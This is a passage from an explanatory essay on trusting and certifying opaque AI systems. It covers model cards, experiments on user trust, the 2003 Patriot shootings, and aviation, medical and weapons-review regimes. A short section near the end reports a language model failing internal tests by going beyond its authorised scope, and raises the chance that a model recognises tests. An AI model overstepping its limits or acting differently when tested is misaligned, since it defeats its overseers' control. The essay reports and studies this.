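| Test data | 1,900 day and 100 night images, half of them showing military vehicles |
| Results | 99% right by day, 80% at night (likely range 72–88%) |
| Known errors | Flags tractors with warm engines at night |
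| Not tested | Fog, snow, smoke, camouflage netting |

The last row is probably the most useful to a crew and the easiest for a developer to leave out. A card is only as good as the testing and honesty behind it, and people may still not use it well. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), a study of how people with different levels of technical knowledge rely on machine recommendations, reported that nobody had yet shown conclusively whether such information helps users, or which ones.

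### Errors seen in testing and errors nobody has seen

If testers find that the system flags warm tractors, the crew can look for tractors, but an error that never appeared in testing can't go on the card. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about Holland Michel's 2021 UNIDIR report, has an example of each. In October 2020, an executive presented a video of a targeting algorithm that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers who knew about this fault could check whether each marked "person" was a tree. But if an infrared sensor mistook a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and no test had included radiators, soldiers would have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

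In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it fails. A crew that knows about the trees has both abilities, but a crew facing the radiators can only correct the system, and only after noticing that something is wrong.

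Testers can sometimes estimate how common unseen kinds of error are, even though they can't describe them. Suppose they ran 3,000 random tests and sorted the mistakes into kinds, and six kinds turned up exactly once. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating the frequency of unseen species puts the chance that the next case will produce a new kind of mistake at about 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%. The reasoning is that if many kinds of error have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet. The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort the mistakes, and it applies only to conditions like those of the tests. Still, a crew told to expect a new kind of error about once in 500 cases is better informed than one told only about the known kinds.

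An enemy makes the problem worse because it has a reason to look for errors the testers missed. According to the Strategist article, an enemy may also, after a few weeks of fighting, abandon the behaviour that a system learned to recognise in peacetime.

### How people respond to a stated accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three randomised experiments on whether a model's stated accuracy affects how much ordinary people trust it. In the first, 1,994 people recruited online read information about 40 real speed dates and guessed whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each guess they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some participants got no accuracy figure, and the others read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on held-out data.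 Everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through, each person learned their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the others did, although its predictions were the same for everyone. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched from their own answer to the model's before the feedback, and about 1.4% after it. Offering ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

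So people pay attention to both the stated accuracy and what they see for themselves. But they saw the model's results on only 20 dates, of which it got 16 right. A model that is really 90% accurate would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time, so 16 out of 20 is weak evidence against a 90% figure measured on a large test. The stated figure deserved more weight than most people gave it after the feedback if the new cases were like the test cases, and less if they were different.

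The second experiment, with 757 people, used a model that got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. When it got all of them right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more than those who had read that it was 60% accurate. When it got 55% right, Yin and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, confirmed that a model's observed accuracy affects trust whether its stated accuracy is 50% or 90%. Yin and colleagues conjecture from the first two experiments that people mostly compare the model's score with their own.

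Trusting a system because it has been accurate so far is reasonable if feedback is quick and the cases stay the same. A drone crew that trained by day would see the vehicle classifier get 99% right, much better than most of them could do, and would then trust it at night too.

People can also misread accuracy figures. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that, in a deception-detection task, any statement about the machine's accuracy made people trust it more, even a statement that it was right 50% of the time. Restating the figure as a frequency, such as how many cases it gets right out of every ten, removed nearly all of this effect. But *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies can help people understand an accuracy figure without necessarily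 improving how they rely on the system.

### Readable models and unusual apartments

If crews could see how a model works, they might catch its mistakes themselves. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this idea with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of an apartment's features. Some people saw the weights, for example $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the prediction. Some versions used two features and others used eight, but their predictions were the same for nearly every apartment.

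People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow it any more closely than others did, though they would have done better on average by copying its answers.

The first experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights, which showed the reason for the mistake, corrected it less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In a third, people first estimated every price without the model, and the difference disappeared. A fourth added a message to some screens pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and again the weights made no significant difference.

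The researchers think the weights hindered users by distracting them from the apartment itself. This is evidence that a readable model doesn't automatically protect its users, though not evidence against readable models as such. The researchers found the weakness by reading the weights and noticing the $350,000, then built an apartment to exploit it. A warning about a known kind of unusual case did help users, and that sort of warning belongs on a model card.

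*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that participants' trust depended more on a model's accuracy than on whether the explanation faithfully described the model. An operator may therefore not notice when an explanation of an opaque model is wrong.

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople with little at stake, and Yin and colleagues warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently. The studies are also several years old. None tested a military crew, and the best evidence about crews comes from an accident.

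### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks flying objects, and its computers classify them, for example as aircraft or as one of several types of missile. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees these classifications as icons on a screen. People wrote the classification rules rather than training a model. The software was still opaque to crews in Burrell's other senses, because it was secret and reading it was not their job.

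On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers thought they were defending themselves and acted on the system's recommendation, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Patriot later classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

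*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who investigated the shootings, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully fix this in software upgrades, and the information did not reach crew training or operating procedures. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The units' culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track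 everything else in the air had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed very poorly. This too had shown up in many training exercises.

Its report also contains a real example of the base-rate problem. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system, an approach the Board thought would suit a heavy missile attack. As an illustration, if the software classified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, an attack by 900 missiles with the same number of friendly flights would produce about four false missile alarms and 900 real ones, so a crew could reasonably fire at all of them. In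 Iraq, with nine real missiles, the same software would have made nearly a third of the missile alarms false.

The true rate of misclassification isn't public, but the results of engagements are. US Patriot units fired on 11 objects, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. They fired on about one in every 20,000 friendly sorties. Both figures measure the software and crews together, and neither shows how much the crews relied on the system, because that would require knowing how many false alarms they rejected.

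Hawley traces the shootings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, as the software took over more and more of the crew's work. He does not put most of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents, puts more weight on the disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the malfunction. That may be true of the misclassification, but it seems too strong as an account of the deaths, since a crew that knew about the fault would have had a reason to wait or to ask someone else.

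Testers had seen this kind of error, so the crews could have known about it. Readable rules did not help the crews, because nobody told them what the tests had found.

### Can trained judgement make up for opacity?

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that well-trained people can offset many of the problems of opacity. They think a commander should not use an opaque system by default. But her capacity for judgement is limited, and tiredness and overload use it up. If she expects to run out before she has made all her critical decisions, and no transparent system or colleague can take over part of the load, she should consider handing some tasks to the opaque system. She should limit where, when and against what it operates, with stricter limits the less she understands it. If she lacks the judgement to do this,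 a superior should take the decision away from her.

They argue that operators can also learn a system's habits without seeing inside it, much as Wood's dog handler learns to read a dog. Accuracy figures also leave out some judgements. A system may correctly identify an enemy soldier without detecting that he is bathing, a detail that might lead a person to hold fire.

Wood and Rebera offer an argument rather than an experiment, and the Patriot case counts against parts of it. One of the limited uses they suggest is delegating the whole targeting process, but only for incoming missiles and drones. Patriot's role in 2003 was similarly limited to stopping ballistic missiles and defending itself against anti-radiation missiles, with no general air defence role. That limit did not protect the Tornado, because the software classified the aircraft as a missile. A limit on the type of target is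 only as reliable as the classifier that applies it. Limits on place and time, such as the safe corridors for returning aircraft that the Defense Science Board recommended, don't have this weakness.

Operators also learn how much to trust a system much more easily when it makes mistakes often. Yin and colleagues' participants adjusted their trust after 20 predictions because the model got several wrong and they saw the score. A Patriot crew could serve for years without seeing the system mistake a friendly jet for a missile. A handler would have the same difficulty with a dog that failed once in 20,000 outings. Simulators could make up for this by showing crews rare errors, but only errors that somebody already knows about. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's advice to train crews on confusing scenarios that include surprises they haven't been briefed on, which might at least teach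 them to expect errors they haven't seen before.

The timing of the handover is also a problem. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of judgement running from 100 to 0, and say that someone who has delegated correctly should finish the day close to 0. This is meant to stop people from delegating out of laziness and losing their skills. But the commander then oversees the opaque system when she is most tired and has the least attention to spare for an odd-looking icon, whereas an engineer would normally want her to have some capacity in reserve.

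They acknowledge automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, and expect good character and honest self-reflection to help against it. Evidence from aviation suggests that skill alone isn't enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and calls opacity a design problem, not an operator problem, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

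Wood and Rebera could fairly reply that the Patriot crews had little of the training they recommend. Among the investigators, Hawley's team called for more skilled crews as well as changes to the automation, and the Board wanted operators to have more control. The apartment experiments also give some support to trained habits, since seeing the model's weights no longer put people at a disadvantage if they had first estimated prices themselves. Wood and Rebera present judgement as one layer of protection, alongside technical safeguards and institutional rules.

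Their argument is strongest for decisions that a commander makes in advance and weakest for a soldier who has seconds to accept or reject an alarm. In 2003, a commander who knew how many friendly aircraft were flying could have ordered crews to check each missile alarm against the flight plan before firing, even if she did not understand the software. But she would have needed to know that Patriot sometimes misidentified aircraft as missiles, which was in the test reports.

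## What certifiers and weapons reviewers accept

An official must approve or reject a system before a crew can decide how far to trust it. Officials in aviation, medicine and weapons law have had to work out what to ask for when a system has no readable logic. They ask for broadly similar things but differ a good deal in how much risk they will accept from such a system.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, calls its approach to machine-learned systems learning assurance. Inspectors examine the data, the training process and the evidence that the model will work on new cases, rather than tracing requirements to code as they do under DO-178C. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's early description of the aim as "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable". In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA listed "limits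 to human comprehension" of a model's behaviour among the challenges for its guidance to address, and did not treat them as grounds for refusal.

EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops camera-based landing guidance, drew the process as a W in a 2021 study. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. The W has an extra dip for training the model and checking it. For the collision alert, the steps would go roughly like this:

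1. The engineer declares the operating conditions, for example distances up to 20 km.
2. She shows that her data cover those conditions, records where the examples came from and how she labelled them, and keeps the training, validation and test sets independent of each other.
3. She trains the network, then checks that it does well enough on new cases and that small disturbances to the inputs don't upset it.
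4. She converts the network for the aircraft's computer, which often means rounding the weights to save memory, and tests the converted version again.
5. She tests the complete box against the requirements.

An inspector can check the second step without understanding the model's weights. Suppose the engineer divides the range of each of the four inputs into ten parts, which gives 10,000 combinations. Her 70,000 training encounters would average seven per combination, but a simulator produces some kinds of encounter far more often than others, so many combinations will have none. For each empty combination that could occur in flight, she has to simulate more encounters or declare the system unfit for it.

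A camera image contains too many numbers for a dataset to cover every possible image. Engineers have to describe the conditions in words, such as rain, dusk or a short runway, and count the images for each combination, so they cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. EASA has run a research project, MLEAP, on how to show that data are complete and representative, but Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives limited guidance on turning declared operating conditions into evidence.

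For the third step, a developer can use the same general formula that Levy and Perl used for their margin of error. With 15,000 independent test encounters, it gives 95% confidence that the network's true error rate is at most about one percentage point above the measured 2.8%. This guarantee holds even though the model is opaque, but only for encounters from the same source as the test set, so it is no stronger than the evidence from the second step.

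EASA also asks for explainability, though not for an account of each weight. In a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that fits the situation. A good model card would supply much of that information.

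The same paper contains a sensible rule for tools used on the ground. A tool may not need approval if somebody independently checks everything it produces. If people rely on its output without such a check, they should have it qualified to a level that matches the risk. This makes opacity irrelevant in some uses, but the check has to be complete. An inspector who reviews only the X-ray images in which a model found a crack can catch its false alarms but not the cracks it missed.

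### EASA's proposed rules

EASA's concept papers are non-binding guidance. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed binding rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that the specifications cover systems that assist people (which EASA calls Level 1) and systems that work with people as a team (Level 2). The proposal is generic, and EASA plans a second one to connect it to the existing rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards those area-by-area requirements in September 2026.

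Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that the proposal restricts how critical an AI system's function may be, at least at first, and forbids safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Manufacturers may retrain a model on the ground and release the new version through a documented change process. They must also monitor the system in use, with measurable indicators that would reveal a decline in performance.

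The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and that AI should meet the same standards as any other system in civil aviation. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, including the kind EASA is writing its specifications for. The association has a point that AI should not be controlled less strictly, but its rule would also exclude a network that a prover had checked for every input in its range, since nobody could follow that network's processing either.

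On 3 June 2026, EASA released the proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA took comments until 12 August. The work is exploratory. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems whose decisions people cannot override.

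### The standard that is still a draft

Manufacturers will also need an agreed technical standard that does for trained models what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and SAE International, a US engineering society, has been working on one since 2019. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE.

The standard has not been published. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration in August 2025, gave a target of June 2026 and reported that about 1,800 comments from a first ballot were still unresolved. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples of how to apply it are due in June 2027.

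The committee says existing standards fall short because people can neither directly understand a design produced by a machine nor trace it to its purpose. The checks on the collision network failed for the same reasons. The draft replaces the missing trace with requirements on performance and data, and the committee writes that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under the draft, the developer and the certifier agree on an error rate in advance, whereas an inspector of the five-line tree would never accept a known error rate.

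The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen in service. It will go no higher than level C of the five levels in DO-178C, whatever the test results. The committee leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue, and security and human factors to other documents. Developers must still begin with the usual analysis of what a failure could do to the aircraft, and they cannot use the standard if that analysis puts the system at level A or B.

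The committee explains this cap as caution about a new technology, but the amount of testing required also supports it. Level C is for failures that reduce safety margins or add to the crew's work without being likely to kill anyone, and aviation rules allow them about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 300,000 hours without a failure to support that rate, which 1,000 simulated copies could run in under two weeks. The same copies would need about three and a half years for level B, which allows a failure once in ten million hours, and about 340 years for level A. The cap is therefore close to the point where statistical testing stops being practical. An alert meant to prevent mid-air collisions would probably need a level above the cap.

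EUROCAE's page also describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is wrong for the frozen models that the first issue covers.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government report from June 2026, found that it was still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence, despite their promise in uses such as collision avoidance.

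### Medicine accepts a trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than the aviation authorities. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's retinas, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year.

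The company froze the software before running the trial that the FDA relied on. The researchers enrolled people with diabetes at primary care offices, where the system would be used, and had the office staff operate it. They compared its answers with a specialist reading centre's grading of separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. They had set minimum sensitivity and specificity beforehand, so nobody could choose targets to fit the results.

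This was much better evidence than Epic had for its first sepsis model, because the patients and operators resembled those expected in actual use. But it measured agreement with expert graders, so it couldn't show that fewer people went blind.

The system is also only partly opaque. Its designers gave it separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs. The FDA did not make that structure a condition, though. In its rule for this class of device, the agency asks for a full description of the algorithm, clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, and training for the people who take the images. It also warns developers not to count several images of one patient as independent tests without a good reason.

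A frozen model eventually goes out of date, and under the older rules a significant change required a new application. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The agency completed its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks. After approval, it can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device's intended use stays the same.

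An eye-screening company might, for instance, plan to retrain its network for a new camera, test it on graded images from that camera, and release it only if sensitivity stays above a stated minimum. Each update needs new test images, because reusing a test set inflates the results.

The FDA's approach suits screening because disease is common enough that a trial with a few hundred patients who have it can show whether a system catches most cases. No trial of that size could establish that a flight control fails less than once in a billion hours. The difference between the two regulators therefore has more to do with the failure rate each one requires than with their attitudes toward opaque systems.

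### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts more than 170 parties to the protocol but fewer than 20 countries known to carry out such reviews. States usually keep the reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell how thorough they are.

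Buchan, a professor of international law, argues that opacity makes good test results harder to rely on. A weapon may have a very successful record of telling combatants from civilians, but without a technical explanation, he writes, this "may be more luck than judgement". If he means chance, he is mistaken, since a weapon that gets 3,000 random cases right has not been lucky. His worry makes more sense if he means that the weapon may be right for the wrong reasons, which would show up only when conditions change. Conditions in war change quickly, and the enemy deliberately changes some of them.

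He puts the burden on the technical experts, who have to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions, such as defensive use only, use only in stable environments, or direct human control at all times. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may prohibit the weapon.

His own example needs no explanation of the model. Tests show that an armed autonomous vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they send the vehicle out only in the conditions where it works. This checklist serves as the list of error rates by condition that a crew needs, and it has legal force.

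Buchan thinks a modified weapon needs a new review only if the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, whereas letting defensive software attack enemy networks would. Retraining is harder to classify because a retrained network has the same job as before but can behave differently in situations that the standard tests don't cover. Reviewers should treat every retraining as material until the weapon has passed its tests again.

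In his Lieber Institute article, Boothby wants tests to reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data that a system will receive, and to show whether it reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed. These are good requirements. He also wants testers to have a complete list of everything that can make an AI system go wrong, including bias, hacking and deception by the system itself, but nobody can supply one. He acknowledges the pressure on reviewers, since a state fighting for survival will pursue any technology that promises an advantage.

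The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. According to Buchan, it reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not other means of warfare, which leaves a gap for software that recommends targets to people. Buchan thinks such software should be reviewed because it feeds directly into attacks. His examples include Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza to mark suspected militants as possible targets.

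The January 2023 edition of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts, and new tests if machine learning changes how the weapon operates. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and engage targets on their own, before development and again before fielding. Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles, which call for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The developer of a neural network can meet those demands without being able to explain any particular output.

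### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, without setting a figure, and to state the accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions. Its transparency article requires these systems to be designed so that users can interpret their output and use it appropriately. A user can do that with an opaque detector if she knows how often its alarms are right in her conditions, so the article doesn't seem to require the model itself to be understandable, though courts haven't yet tested that reading.

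The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Aviation gets the requirements indirectly, through EASA, which drafted its November 2025 specifications in response to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems.

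### A refusal based on behaviour

No certifier approves general-purpose language models before release, so developers make that decision themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

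OpenAI did not need to read the model's weights or run many tests to reach this decision, because a few clear violations are enough to show that a model oversteps. If a model oversteps in tests, its developer has little reason to hope it will behave better in use, even if it can recognise tests.

The decision is weaker as a precedent for certification because OpenAI designed and ran the tests, judged the results, and could reverse it without anyone's approval.

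### Which doors stay closed

None of these regimes rejects a system solely because it is opaque. Buchan's standard for weapons comes closest, because it keeps restrictions on an unexplained system until someone justifies lifting them, but he would still let a reviewer approve one with conditions. The pilots' association would make opacity grounds for refusal, but EASA's proposal does not.

Opacity still matters because it leaves developers to rely mostly on testing. Under the draft standard, aviation therefore keeps trained models out of functions whose failure could kill and doesn't let them learn in service. The FDA authorises one narrow use at a time, so IDx-DR's authorisation for diabetic eye disease doesn't cover glaucoma. Weapons reviewers can prohibit a weapon's use in particular places or weather conditions, or against particular targets. Boothby singles out the decision to use nuclear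 weapons as one for which states may demand complete trust.

The aviation cap depends on both how software is made and whether people can read it. A five-branch decision tree fitted to the engineer's 100,000 encounters is machine learning, so ED-324 would cap it at level C too. But she could write the tree's thresholds into the requirements and give a reason for each, which she can't do with the network's 369 weights. She could then code the thresholds by hand and certify the result as ordinary software under DO-178C, up to level A.
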